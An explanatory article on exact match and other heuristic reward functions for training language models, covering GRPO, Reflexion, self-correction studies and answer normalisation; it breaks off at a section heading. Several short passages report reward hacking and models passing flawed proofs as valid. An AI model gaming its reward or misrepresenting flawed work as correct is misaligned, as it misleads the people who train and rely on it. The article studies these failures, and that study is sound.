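# Exact match and other heuristic scoring functions as rewards for language model reasoning

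## Scores, reference answers and two ways of learning from them

A large language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers first train it to predict existing text. To make it better at mathematics or programming, they can then let it attempt problems, score each attempt, and use the scores to improve later attempts. This is reinforcement learning, and the score is usually called a reward. Often a short program, handwritten for one kind of task, assigns the score. The simplest is exact match, which tidies the model's final answer and a stored correct answer, then gives 1 if they are the same string of characters and 0 otherwise. Other programs run the model's code against tests, or apply rules of thumb about how an agent behaved. These programs are all heuristics, meaning that each measures something close to what the designer wants and needs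 little enough computation to run millions of times.

### From a question to a score

A dataset might store the question "Write 16/64 in lowest terms" with a reference answer, 1/4. The prompt consists of the question and a formatting instruction, commonly to put the final answer in a box (a typesetting command that a program can find easily). The model being trained, called the policy, writes that both numbers divide by 16, so the fraction equals 1/4, and puts 1/4 in the box.

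A program now extracts the answer by copying out the contents of the box. Other extraction rules exist. In the training recipe of *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, the extractor for grade-school word problems takes the last number in the response. The program then normalises the extracted answer, removing stray spaces and the like, and compares it with the reference answer. In the notation of *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, the score is

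r(y, a) = 1 if â(y) = a, and 0 otherwise,

where y is the response, a the reference answer and â(y) the answer extracted from y. Nothing else in the response affects the score. A policy that boxes "0.25" has answered with the right number and may still get 0, depending on the normalisation rules. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the method simple but brittle for this reason.

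### Why score the answer and not the reasoning

The designer presumably wants a model that can reduce fractions. Suppose a second response cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. The method is invalid (it would turn 16/62 into 1/2), but the boxed answer matches, so the response scores 1. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, call the final-answer reward an unreliable proxy for correct reasoning, because a model can reach the right answer through flawed logic or lucky errors.

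Designers use the proxy anyway, mostly because it takes less work. Checking a derivation requires a mathematician or another model, while comparing two strings takes almost no computation, and exam questions come with answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on an influential reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives two more reasons. The developers suspected that rewarding human-approved patterns of reasoning would keep the model from finding better ones. They had also seen learned reward models lead to reward hacking, where the policy raises its score without doing the task the score was meant to measure.

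Training on rule-based rewards alone raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers, from 15.6% to 77.9%. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, such a reward need not be perfect, but it must be reliable enough that optimising it improves performance on the real task.

Whether it meets that standard depends on what counts as the real task. It falls short for proofs, because many theorems have no final answer to compare, and Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and pass flawed ones as valid. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 puzzle-like tasks with a reward that depended only on the answer. To test whether the written reasoning mattered, they cut it off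 at successive points, forced an answer, and measured how far the model's confidence in its original answer moved. In their main experiments, with a 3-billion-parameter model, this measure fell over training on 19 of the 40 tasks. On 18 it ended close to zero, which means the model had in effect settled on its answer before writing any reasoning.

On tasks where the reasoning had little influence, a model trained to answer directly did about as well, so these tasks may not need written steps. On the tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, the reasoning reliably came to matter more. The experiment shows that accuracy can improve while the reasoning becomes less relevant to it, but not that this happens in hard mathematics, where a model can seldom do without the steps.

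### What can assign the score

"Evaluator" is a convenient word for whatever assigns a score to an attempt, though many papers say "verifier". An evaluator that somebody wrote as a program is a checker, and an evaluator that is itself a trained model is a judge. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of evaluator errors, sort evaluators by what they compare a response with. With hand-written rules about behaviour added, the main families are these:

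- Answer checkers extract a final answer and compare it with a reference answer, by string rules, numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra.
- Execution checkers run the response, for example a program against a set of unit tests, or a formal proof in a proof checker such as Lean.
- Hand-written rules about behaviour test how a response or an agent conducted itself, for instance whether a text obeys a length limit or an agent keeps repeating one action.
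- Learned judges are language models that assess the response. The judge that Su, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, trained takes the question, the reference answer and the last line of the response, and returns either 0 or 1 or a probability that the answer is correct.

Real systems combine scoring functions. The reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, gave equal weight to a check on accuracy and a check on format (whether the reasoning sat between the required tags).

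### Two kinds of error

An evaluator makes a false negative error when it rejects a correct response and a false positive error when it accepts an incorrect one. The invented counts below cover 1,000 responses, of which 600 are correct.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 540 | 60 (false negatives) | 600 |
| Incorrect responses | 4 (false positives) | 396 | 400 |

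The false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that the evaluator rejects, here 60 of 600, or 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of incorrect responses that it accepts, here 4 of 400, or 1%. Recall, the share of correct responses that it accepts, is 1 minus the false-negative rate, or 90%. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, here 540 of 544, or 99.3%. These invented numbers are close to those Gupta and Joshi report for rule-based checkers on mathematics, which have a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall between 0.86 and 0.93.

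Precision depends on the policy as well as on the evaluator. If the two error rates stay the same but only 100 of the 1,000 responses are correct, the evaluator accepts 90 correct responses and 9 incorrect ones, and precision drops to 91% even though the evaluator has not changed. Precision measured on a strong model's outputs is therefore a poor estimate of the same evaluator's precision on a weak model's outputs.

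All these counts also depend on what "correct" means. In most studies, it means that the final answer is right, so the response that struck out the sixes is a true positive. Gupta and Joshi point out that the same response becomes a false positive if the designer intends to reward valid reasoning.

### Written feedback or new weights

A score can change later attempts in two ways. The first leaves the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, unchanged. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a language model turns a failing score into a written note on what went wrong, and that note is included in the prompt for the next attempt at the task. The second way is to update the weights, so that the change carries over to every later prompt.

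The second use has been called "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, since *Tulu 3* introduced the term. In the existing practice, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's preferences between responses and then train the policy to score well on it. RLVR keeps that objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. *Tulu 3* cites earlier work that had used answer matching to improve mathematics alone, and it extended the approach to instructions with checkable constraints. Its training set had about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems scored by matching the extracted answer, and half instructions with a constraint that a small purpose-written function could check. A correct response earned 10 points and an incorrect one 0.

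The gains were modest for the 8-billion-parameter model, which went from 84.3% to 87.6% on the grade-school problems and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. The 70-billion-parameter model's score on the grade-school problems did not change. Adding a learned reward model's scores to the verifiable ones made the results noisier. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made much larger gains a couple of months later, and by April 2026 Yu and colleagues described RLVR as a standard part of how developers finish training a language model.

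### How GRPO turns scores into an update

*Tulu 3* used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how high a score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which does without the second network. It was first used with a learned reward model, but it works with any score. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the average score of that group serves as the expectation. For a group of G responses with scores r_1 to r_G, the advantage of response i is

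A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

The training step then applies the same advantage to every token of a response, making each more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If the response that struck out the sixes gets a positive advantage, striking them out becomes more probable along with the answer. A cap on the change in any one step and a penalty for drifting away from a reference model (the KL penalty) usually limit how far the policy moves.

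Suppose the policy attempts the fraction question eight times and two responses match the reference answer. The scores are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each correct response therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Some software divides by seven rather than eight when computing the standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.) The eight advantages add up to zero. They also don't depend on the scale of the scores. Scores of 10 and 0 would give the same two values, as would the +1 and −1 used by *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University.

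The rarer outcome in a group gets the larger advantage. If one response in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. These values are the same if the one accepted response is a false positive, and Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the evaluator accepts.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate a group's total contribution to the update. In the example, the two correct responses together carry a weight of 2 × 1.73 / 8 = 0.433, and the six wrong ones together carry a weight of −0.433. The update is therefore 0.433 times the difference between the average direction that favours the correct responses and the average direction that favours the wrong ones. This multiplier equals the standard deviation of the scores, as it does for any group with scores of 0 and 1. If k of G responses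 are correct, it is √(k(G − k)) / G, which peaks at 0.5 for an even split. The proof covers the first step after sampling and leaves out the two safeguards.

The multiplier is zero when all eight responses fail or all eight succeed. If all eight fail, every score equals the mean, and the advantage formula gives zero divided by zero. Implementations set the advantage to 0 in that case, as *SCOPE-RL* notes, and do the same when all eight succeed. *ExTra* (2026), another paper on training with grouped responses, states in a short lemma that the part of the update that comes from the reward is then exactly zero, leaving only the KL penalty, if there is one. The policy therefore learns nothing about the task from such a group, regardless of how much computation the eight attempts used.

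Unanimous groups are common. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G responses is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem that it solves 5% of the time, a group of eight is unanimous about 66% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to about 215,000 mathematics problems, using the success rate of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, over 64 recorded attempts at each. At a group size of eight, 44% of the problems would have produced no update. At a group size of 64, the figure was still 17%, partly because the model had failed every recorded attempt on 4% of the problems and solved another 7% every time. These percentages are specific to that model and problem collection, and they change as a policy improves.

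*DAPO* discards groups whose answers all get the same score and samples more prompts until mixed groups fill the batch. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 42% to 50% with this step, the last in a series of changes. More sampling cannot help with a problem that the policy never solves, because GRPO has no success to compare the failures with. Reflexion does not need a success, because the model can write a note about a single failed attempt.

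## How Reflexion turns a score into written feedback

Reflexion runs three components in a loop: an actor, an evaluator and a self-reflection model. The actor and the self-reflection model are language models with different instructions, while the evaluator can be either a program or a language model. In the design of Shinn and colleagues, attempt t runs like this:

1. The actor produces a trajectory τ_t, the full record of its reasoning, its actions and the responses to them. Its prompt contains the task and any notes in the memory.
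2. The evaluator computes a score r_t from τ_t.
3. If the score is a pass, the loop stops and returns the attempt.
4. If it is a fail, the self-reflection model reads τ_t, r_t and the memory, and writes a note sr_t on what went wrong and what to do instead.
5. The note joins the memory, which keeps only the latest one to three notes, and the actor starts the task again.

The cap on the memory kept prompts within the length models could read in 2023. Reflexion also limits the number of attempts. For example, it stops after three failures in a row on the question-answering task.

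What happens after an attempt depends on the evaluator. If it accepts a wrong attempt (a false positive), the loop ends with a wrong answer. If it rejects a correct one (a false negative), the self-reflection model has to explain a failure that did not happen, and the actor redoes correct work.

### What the note adds to one bit

One of the paper's examples comes from ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household chores. The agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp, in a room with 18 places to look. It searches the drawers, then walks to desk 1, which has both a mug and a lamp. It picks up the mug and decides it must now find a lamp. It goes to desk 2, which has no lamp, writes that it has found one, and tries twice to switch it on. Nothing happens, and the attempt fails.

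The score for this attempt is a single bit, the same as for any other failure. GRPO would apply it equally to every token, including those from the search that found the mug. The note records that the lamp was on desk 1 and sets out a plan to go there, find the lamp, and then look for the mug. On its second attempt, the agent goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug, switches on the lamp and succeeds in three actions.

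In the note, though, the agent wrongly blames the order of its search. The task doesn't require finding the lamp first, and on the successful attempt the agent took the mug first. Its mistake was walking away from a desk that had both objects on it. The part of the note that helped was probably the lamp's location, which remained correct because the simulation resets to the same room.

In another example, the question was about an actor in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!*. The agent had looked up the wrong actor, Gorden Kaye, and the note's advice was to look him up again. The retry succeeded after the agent searched for Sam Kelly instead. A successful retry is therefore weak evidence that the note explained the failure correctly.

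### The evaluators

Shinn and colleagues used a different evaluator for each kind of task.

HotPotQA is a dataset of questions whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The evaluator checks the agent's answer for an exact match with the stored one, and the agent learns only whether it was correct. Some agents received the relevant text and only had to reason about it. Others used ReAct, in which the model alternates between writing a thought and taking an action, here a Wikipedia search.

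ALFWorld signals when a task is complete, but not when an attempt has become hopeless. Reflexion therefore uses a hand-written rule that ends an attempt if the agent repeats the same action and gets the same response for more than 3 cycles, or if it takes more than 30 actions. Reflexion also tries having a language model classify the attempt instead. The hand-written rule needs neither a stored answer nor any understanding of the task, but it can cut off an attempt that was about to succeed. Opening a closed drawer takes a second action, so a thorough search of a room with 18 places to look uses up most of the 30 actions.

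For programming tasks, the model writes its own unit tests. The system discards any that are not valid code, keeps up to six, and accepts a program only if it passes all of them. This evaluator checks programs by running code, but its reliability depends on the model that wrote the tests. The benchmark's official tests grade only the final submission.

### Results

On ALFWorld, a GPT-3 agent using Reflexion with the hand-written rule completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials. A comparison agent that restarted under the same conditions but wrote no notes stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. The paper reports a 22 percentage point advantage for Reflexion. Because both agents could start again, the difference comes from the notes and not from the extra attempts.

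The HotPotQA experiments used 100 questions. When agents received the relevant text, accuracy rose from 60% to 77% with text-davinci-003, from 57% to 71% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 68% to 80% with GPT-4. When they had to search for it, accuracy rose from 30% to 55% with text-davinci-003, from 26% to 38% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 39% to 51% with GPT-4. Reflexion also tested agents with only the latest trajectory in the prompt, to separate the effect of the note from that of remembering the failed attempt. Adding the note raised accuracy by a further 8 points, or 8 questions.

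Reflexion did not help on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The test used 100 shopping requests and ended after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving. The agent's notes were unhelpful, and the paper concludes that the method fails on tasks that demand very varied exploration. Reflexion also did not help a weaker model, StarChat-beta, which scored 26% on the HumanEval programming benchmark with or without it.

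The programming results with GPT-4 were mixed. In the table, "passing" and "failing" refer to the tests that the model wrote for itself.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone | With Reflexion | Passing programs that were wrong | Failing programs that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1% | 40% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest problems) | 60.0% | 68.0% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16% | 59% |
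| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | 16% | 51% |
| LeetcodeHard, Python (40 problems) | 7.5% | 15.0% | not reported | not reported |

### Why MBPP got worse

HumanEval and MBPP are both collections of short programming problems, and GPT-4 without Reflexion did equally well on the Python versions of both. Shinn and colleagues attribute Reflexion's different results on the two to wrong programs that passed the tests the model wrote itself. On MBPP Python, 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval Python.

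Reflexion labels this figure "FP", but it is 1 minus precision, not the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong programs that pass. The two can differ widely. Suppose the figures describe first submissions, 80 in 100 of which are correct. To match the MBPP Python row, about 84 of the 100 programs must pass their tests and 16 must fail. About 13 of the 84 are wrong, as are about 7 of the 16. The tests therefore accept 13 of 20 wrong programs, a false-positive rate of roughly two thirds. The same calculation for HumanEval Python gives about 5%.

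False positives on this scale explain why Reflexion gained so little on MBPP, but not why it scored below the baseline on MBPP Python. If a wrong program passes on the first attempt, GPT-4 would have submitted a wrong program without Reflexion too. To finish below the baseline, the loop has to turn correct programs into wrong ones, which starts with a false negative, a correct program that fails its tests. On MBPP Python, 59% of the programs that failed their tests were correct, the highest share in the table. MBPP Rust had the same share of wrong programs among those that passed, but its score still rose.

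Reflexion nevertheless prefers false negatives to false positives in this loop, because a false positive ends the search. After a false negative, the agent can look at the failing test, conclude that the test is wrong, and keep its program. This argument is fair if the model recognises bad tests, but the MBPP result suggests that GPT-4 often did not.

Their ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, point the same way. They used the 50 hardest HumanEval problems in Rust, so each problem is worth 2 points:

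- GPT-4 alone solved 60%.
- With reflection but no tests, it solved 52%. The agent could not tell when a program was already right, so it kept editing and did damage.
- With tests but no written reflection, it solved 60%. The tests caught errors, but the fixes did not address them.
- With both, it solved 68%.

The best version solved eight more problems than the worst, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain, but larger studies have since found the same result for reflection without tests.

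### The stored answer as a stopping signal

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) objected to the HotPotQA results in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Exact match compares each attempt with the correct answer, so scoring requires the answer the agent is trying to find. The agent stops as soon as an attempt matches, so it never revises a correct answer, and accuracy can only rise or stay level. On a real question, where the correct answer isn't available for comparison, the agent could change a right answer to a wrong one.

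To measure how much this mattered, they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer, criticise their own answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one condition the stored answer determined when to stop, and in the other the models always completed both rounds. The benchmarks were GSM8K (grade-school word problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) and the same 100 HotPotQA questions that Shinn and colleagues used, this time without access to any text. To save money, they gave GPT-4 only 200 questions from each of the two larger benchmarks.

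| Model and benchmark | First answer | Stored answer determines when to stop | No stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

All of the gains turned into losses. GPT-3.5 probably collapsed on CommonSenseQA partly because of the prompt's wording, which told the model to find problems with its previous answer. A model that takes this literally will treat every answer as wrong, as if the evaluator had rejected them all, and the wrong options in CommonSenseQA are plausible enough for the model to switch to.

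A multiple-choice test shows how much the words "wrong, try again" are worth. Take someone who knows nothing and guesses among five options. On 100 questions they get 20 right. Told which 80 are wrong, they guess among the four remaining options and get another 20. With three options left for the remaining 60 questions, they get 20 more, and after four retries they have a perfect score without having learned anything about the subject. In general, if a fraction x of the answers is right and m options remain untried on each of the others, the next guess raises expected accuracy to

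x + (1 − x)/m.

Huang and colleagues took the CommonSenseQA results, kept each model's first answers and replaced its revisions with random guesses. After two rounds, guessing would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, slightly below the 89.7% it reached by criticising itself. GPT-4 would have reached 91.0% by guessing, well above the 85.5% it reached by criticising itself.

HotPotQA answers are mostly open-ended, so elimination is less useful there, but it can still help. One Reflexion example asks which of two musicians, Jonny Craig and Pete Doherty, has belonged to more bands. The agent answers Doherty and learns that this is incorrect. On the retry it counts seven bands for each man but concludes that Craig has been in more, and scores 1.

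An experiment in the Reflexion paper answers part of the objection. The agents without reflection also retried only the questions that exact match had rejected, with enough randomness in their sampling for the answers to vary, but they solved none of those questions. Knowing when to stop was therefore not enough. The agent also needed to see what it had tried, and the written reflection helped further. But all of that help depended on checking answers against the stored one, so the HotPotQA figures don't estimate how well Reflexion would answer questions without stored answers.

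The objection does not apply to every task. Programming assignments often come with tests, and Huang and colleagues themselves accept that running the code against them gives the model a legitimate signal. The ALFWorld rule needs only a record of the agent's own actions. Reflexion's programming agent wrote its own tests, so its gain on HumanEval did not depend on hidden answers. Using stored answers is also legitimate in training, where the aim is to do better on other questions.

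### A reflection on a failure that did not happen

Exact match can reject a correct response even where a stored answer is legitimate. Suppose the question is "In which city did Alan Turing take his first degree?" and the reference answer is "Cambridge". If the agent reasons correctly and answers "Cambridge, England", it scores 0 because the strings differ.

The self-reflection model receives the attempt, the verdict and an instruction to explain what went wrong, but not the reference answer. A plausible note would be: "I confused Turing's first degree with his doctorate. Next time I should check where he studied later." On the next attempt the agent finds that Turing took his doctorate at Princeton, answers "Princeton", and gets another 0. The memory now contains a false explanation, and the next note has to build on it. On its third attempt, a lucky agent might return to its first answer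 without "England" and score 1. The log would then make it look as if the model had learned from its mistakes, when it had only learned to write a shorter answer.

This case is harder to recover from than a bad unit test, which a programming agent can read and dispute. The verdict "incorrect" includes no details to check, so the preference for false negatives in programming does not carry over to question answering.

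A correct rejection can also give no information about the reasoning. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) searched for harmless-looking instructions that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. The instruction they found mixed trivia about honey and dolphins with the usual formatting rule, and it cut the score from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the formatting rule's placeholder, `<final answer>`, instead of a number. A self-reflection model told only that the answer was incorrect might well look for a mathematical error.

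### Reflection without an outside score

Several later studies have tested whether newer models can correct themselves without help, and Reflexion has done poorly without outside information. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, ran it with and without external tools such as search, on roughly 100 questions from each of several datasets, and averaged the results over several models. Reflexion lowered scores by 11 points on HotPotQA, 19 on GSM8K and 10 on MATH when it had no tools, but raised them by 7, 3 and 6 when it did.

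However, the same study found that Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output without outside help, gained 5 points on GSM8K and 7 on MATH. How the prompt asks for the revision evidently matters, as it did for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA.

People are better than models at revising answers. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, gave models and human annotators a question and an earlier answer, and let them keep or revise the answer. On 709 four-option mathematics questions, average human accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. None of the five models' scores changed by more than 1.4 points, and only DeepSeek-R1 improved. On a second task, predicting the star ratings of 908 film reviews, revision made all five models less accurate and people more accurate. Two newer models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2, showed the same pattern.

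Tao and colleagues attribute this to a lack of new outside information. They argue that without it, rereading an earlier answer cannot reduce uncertainty about the right one, so the model is in effect just answering again. This is too strong as a general principle, since the human annotators also had no new information and still improved. A reasoner with limited time can learn something by computing it, for instance by substituting a solution back into an equation.

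Models can correct themselves on problems whose answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on satisfiability problems, which ask for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. These values are hard to find but can be checked by putting them into the formula. After one round of revision without an external score, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 76% to 94%, Mistral Large from 35% to 65%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. No model changed more than 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong.

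Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easily a solver could verify an answer in each subtask of that reasoning benchmark. Self-correction tended to help more on subtasks with higher ratings (a rank correlation of 0.65). Whether anything can check the answer therefore seems to matter more than whether the check happens inside or outside the model.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that on HotPotQA questions of medium difficulty, reflection helped when most or all of a model's candidate answers were wrong, and often hurt when half or more were right. An evaluator that triggers reflection only after real failures therefore limits it to the cases where it helps.

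Reasoning models, which RLVR trains to think at length before answering, reflect without being prompted, but most of this reflection doesn't change the answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) took 3,427 mathematics responses from each of eight such models and found every point where the model reached a candidate answer. In over 90% of cases the next candidate confirmed the previous one, and for most models fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. *FoE* (2026) adds that when reasoning models go on to produce further solutions, false corrections and refusals to correct become more common than real corrections.

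Reflective text may be more useful as training data. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models on responses cut off after either the first or the sixth candidate answer, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Training on the longer responses raised final accuracy by about 4 points. Only 0.3 points of that gain came from better correction, and the rest came from better first answers.

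An outside verdict does not guarantee a useful note, either. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions for a psychological test, under explicit rules such as not copying published items. Three language-model judges identified the items that broke a rule, and the model then explained each failure and tried again. The share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%. But items that were valid the first time were still counted as valid, so the share could not have fallen, just like accuracy under Huang and colleagues' stopping signal. Of the retries that failed, 85% failed in the same category as before. With few categories, some repetition would happen by chance, but a model that had understood its own explanation should have repeated the same kind of failure less often.

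One reason for such results is that models often find nothing wrong when they check their own reasoning. In *ReFlect*, Huang (2026) had two models of about 70 billion parameters stop every three steps and audit their reasoning against a checklist. Of 100 audits examined, 90 raised no issue, and the checklist changed an answer in 1 of 120 runs. In related tests, models asked to judge answers accepted at least 76% of the wrong ones. Reflexion, which had feedback from the task environment, solved 19.2% of a mixed set of 300 difficult problems, compared with 13.4% for Self-Refine, which relies on self-criticism alone, and 15.0% for a single direct answer. Handing the mathematics and finance problems to ordinary Python code raised the figure to 28.0%.

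### From notes to prompts and training data

Reflexion's notes apply to one task and disappear when it ends. Later methods also explain a score in words, but use the explanation beyond a single task.

Agrawal and colleagues use written feedback to improve the prompt for a whole class of tasks. Their method, GEPA, uses the text that evaluators often produce while computing a score. For example, a compiler prints an error message, which the reward function then reduces to a 0. GEPA's feedback function returns both the score and the text. The method runs the current prompt on a small batch of training questions, and a language model reads the attempts, scores and feedback and proposes a new prompt. If the new prompt scores better on the same batch, it joins a pool of candidates, which GEPA compares on a validation set. The pool keeps any prompt that does best on at least one validation question,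 so that the search does not settle too early on a single approach.

The objection about stopping signals does not apply to GEPA, because it uses stored answers only for training and selection and then tests the final prompt on new questions. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six benchmarks, using the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3. GEPA averaged 54.9%, GRPO 48.9%, and the untouched model 45.2%. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per benchmark, while GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100.

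The largest difference was on HotPotQA, where GEPA raised the score from 42% to 62% and GRPO raised it only to 43%. GEPA's prompt explained how to write a second search query that would find what the first had missed, a lesson that fits in a paragraph. GRPO did better on the 2025 AIME, raising the score from 27% to 38%, while GEPA raised it to 32%. Skill at competition mathematics may be harder to write down, though GEPA did raise the score of a stronger model, GPT-4.1 Mini, from 49% to 59% on the same problems.

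*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) stays close to the original Reflexion, adapting it for agents that control household devices. After every action, a language model checks for confused reasoning and repeated errors, so the agent can write a note and use it within the same attempt. The algorithm multiplies the running score by each new verdict, 0 or 1. A single 0 therefore keeps the score at 0, and the agent writes another note at every later step even if that verdict was wrong. On commands involving several devices, the method helped little compared with tuning the model on examples. It looked more promising for recovering from failures such as power cuts, although that test set had only 50 cases.

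Written lessons can also be trained into a model's weights. For *Agent-Reflex* (2026), Dong, Yang and colleagues built 557 simulated tool environments and made the tools fail at random, in ways copied from real error logs. An analyser model and an automatic verifier labelled each attempt as a success or a failure. The analyser then wrote 1,170 recovery rules from pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same task. To create training data, the researchers restored a failed attempt to the moment before its first error, added the matching rule to the prompt, and let the model continue. If the verifier confirmed that the model had completed the task, they used the continuation as a training example but removed the rule from the prompt, so that the model would learn to recover without it.

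Some rules in this procedure can be incorrect diagnoses, because a rule produces no training example unless it leads to a recovery that the verifier accepts. The verifier must be reliable, mainly because false positives train the model on bad recoveries, which is worse than losing good ones to false negatives.

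## How exact match compares answers, and why it rejects correct ones

An exact-match check extracts the answer, normalises it and compares it with the reference answer. Only the comparison tests whether the answer is right, but a mistake in extraction or normalisation produces the same 0 as a wrong answer.

### Extraction

In some setups, the model must put its answer after a fixed phrase instead of in a box. The checker in *Omni-R1* (2026), a paper on reasoning over images and text, looks for a marker such as "Final Answer:" and then removes stray punctuation and lead-in phrases such as "Answer is". A checker can also take the last number in the response, which requires no marker, but if the response ends "so she has 12 apples left after 3 days", it extracts 3 instead of 12.

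According to Gupta and Joshi, the extraction rule alone can change a model's score on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. By comparison, the smaller *Tulu 3* model gained only 1.7 points on that benchmark from its training.

### Normalisation

Question answering has had a standard form of exact match since SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset that Stanford researchers released in 2016. Its scoring script converts the response and the reference answer to lower case, deletes all punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapses repeated spaces. If the two strings are then identical, the score is 1. "The Eiffel Tower." matches "eiffel tower", but "Cambridge, England" becomes "cambridge england" and still doesn't match "cambridge". SQuAD's test questions come with several people's answers, and a response needs to match only one. HotPotQA uses the same normalisation but stores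 a single answer to each question, so it is more likely to reject a correct answer that is worded differently.

These rules wouldn't work in mathematics, because deleting punctuation turns both 1/3 and 1.3 into 13, and turns -5 into 5. Mathematical checkers instead remove whatever affects only how an answer looks. Models usually write mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which `\frac{1}{3}` and `\dfrac{1}{3}` print the same fraction at different sizes. A typical normaliser rewrites one as the other and strips dollar signs, spacing commands, units and degree signs. Developers add these rules case by case. For example, the normaliser published with MATH has a rule that turns 0.5 into 1/2, but no such rule for 0.25.

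### Comparing by string, by number and by algebra

After normalisation, the checker can compare the two answers as strings, as numbers or as algebraic expressions. Many checkers try several methods in turn. The one in *Omni-R1* tries numerical comparison first, then algebraic comparison, then cautious text matching, with a few special rules for cases such as multiple-choice letters. The table shows how each method handles four responses when the reference answer is 1/3.

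| Response | As a string | As a number, relative tolerance 0.0001 | As algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12/36 | rejected | accepted | accepted |
| 0.333 | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| one third | rejected | no number to compare | no expression to compare |
| 1/3. (with a full stop) | accepted only if normalisation removes the full stop | depends on the parser | depends on the parser |

A numerical comparison computes both values and accepts a response x for a reference answer a if

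|x − a| ≤ t × |a|,

where t is the relative tolerance. The program must first be able to work out a fraction, which a simple conversion from text to number cannot do. For 12/36 the difference is then zero. For 0.333 it is 1/3000, or 0.1% of 1/3, which is ten times the tolerance. Even 0.3333 lies exactly on the boundary.

A symbolic comparison uses a computer algebra system, usually the Python library SymPy, to parse both answers into expressions, subtract one from the other and try to simplify the difference to zero. This works for 12/36, and also for pairs such as 2^(−2/3) and 1/∛4, which no string rule would match. But no algorithm can recognise every expression that equals zero, so checkers set a time limit of a few seconds. The method also needs a mathematical expression to parse, so it can't match an answer written in words, such as "one third".

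Rejecting "one third" is clearly a false negative, but classifying the rejection of 0.333 requires knowing the question as well as the two answers. If the question asked for an exact value, the checker is right to reject 0.333, but if it asked for three decimal places, the reference answer should have been 0.333.

### Why 10,001 can pass for 10,000

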